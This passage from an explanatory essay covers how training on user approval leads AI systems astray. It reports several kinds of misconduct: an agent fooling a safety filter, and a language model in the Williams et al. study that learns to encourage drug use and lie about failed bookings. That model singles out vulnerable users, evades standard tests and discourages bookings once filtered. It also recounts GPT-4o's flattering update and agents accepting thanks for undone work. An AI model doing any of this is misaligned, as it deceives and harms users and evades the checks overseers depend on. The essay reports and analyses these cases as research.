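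Langlois and Everitt also mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool the filter that was supposed to block its dangerous actions. But if an agent ignores interventions by never learning from changes to its actions, it also won't learn to avoid damaging its own motors, because a broken motor changes its actions too.

Stopping an agent should have a different effect from criticising it. "Stop, it's starting to rain" should leave the robot's values unchanged, while "stop, you're going to break that" should change them. Yell At Your Robot depends on the robot learning from interruptions. The trainer's words often make clear which kind of interruption is meant, which a button press can't do. If the system turns every "stop" into a −1, it will have the same problem as the warehouse robot, which learned to avoid the place where people stopped it.

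### Learning to please the user

Language models can influence their trainers more easily than a warehouse robot can, because they talk to people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers train a language model to win its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and had it talk to another language model, which played the users and rated the replies. Training made replies with a thumbs up more likely and replies with a thumbs down less likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

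They chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

| Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Encouragement | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | News that the booking worked | To lie, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is undecided about something harmful | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
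| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree, even with extreme views |

At first, the model behaved well in almost all of these situations, apart from giving some bad advice to undecided users. It learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. The two largest conversation types in the study lasted only one or two turns, so the model could learn this behaviour without long-term planning, simply because the immediate ratings rewarded the wrong thing. An agent that considers only immediate feedback would have the same problem.

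In the first version of the experiment, all the users rewarded harmful replies. This is implausible for people seeking help with a drug problem, so Williams and colleagues made most of these users reward good advice. Even when only 2 percent were vulnerable and still rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. The harm would barely change an average over all users.

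Standard tests of flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful behaviour too, with the trained models scoring no worse than the original. Mixing in safety examples during training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. A more effective remedy was to have a second language model remove harmful-looking conversations from the data before training. This often helped, but in the booking task it made the harmful behaviour subtler. The agent stopped lying about bookings and started to discourage people from making them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

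No real people took part in the experiments, and Williams and colleagues call one of their four setups, in which users enjoy the harmful activity and rate the model more highly for it, unrealistic. The experiments show what this kind of training can produce if some users reward harmful replies, but they don't measure how many real users do. The researchers found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the effects aren't peculiar to one small model. They also cite a lower-stakes study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which training on people's ratings taught language models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right.

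A few months later, a milder case occurred with ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

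The update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This account is the company's early assessment and doesn't test each change separately, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

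OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but a test of whether users like a model can't detect that it pleases them too much. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. None of its required tests measured flattery, and it said it would add some that did.

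In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation. Measuring long-term satisfaction should catch advice that people regret a week later. Personalisation is a more doubtful remedy, because Williams and colleagues found that their model could target vulnerable users only when it had information about them. They note that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, since a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

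### Whether words are safer than ratings

The cases of manipulation and flattery above all involved ratings. Some of Williams and colleagues' simulated users also wrote replies, but the training used only their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. There is less evidence about written feedback. The closest cases are Kongsilp's agents, which trained on polite thanks for failed work, and Cursor's coding agent, which asked questions to put off risky edits. Neither case is deliberate deception, and Cursor's rewards came only partly from what users wrote.

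Words give a trainer more ways to catch a problem. A user can write "that's kind, but is it true?", which would be hard to express with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Self-distillation could then penalise the flattery in a reply and keep the useful advice. A system that reduces the message to a positive or negative score would lose this advantage.

Feedback in words can't correct an error the user doesn't know about. Customers thanked Kongsilp's agents, for example, for work the agents hadn't done. If a traveller answers a false report of a booking with "Great, thanks!", nothing in the message casts doubt on the report, so self-distillation has no basis for making it less likely. The traveller may find out at the airport and complain in detail, but the complaint would then belong to a new conversation, and a system that pairs each reply with the next message would not connect it to the false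 report.
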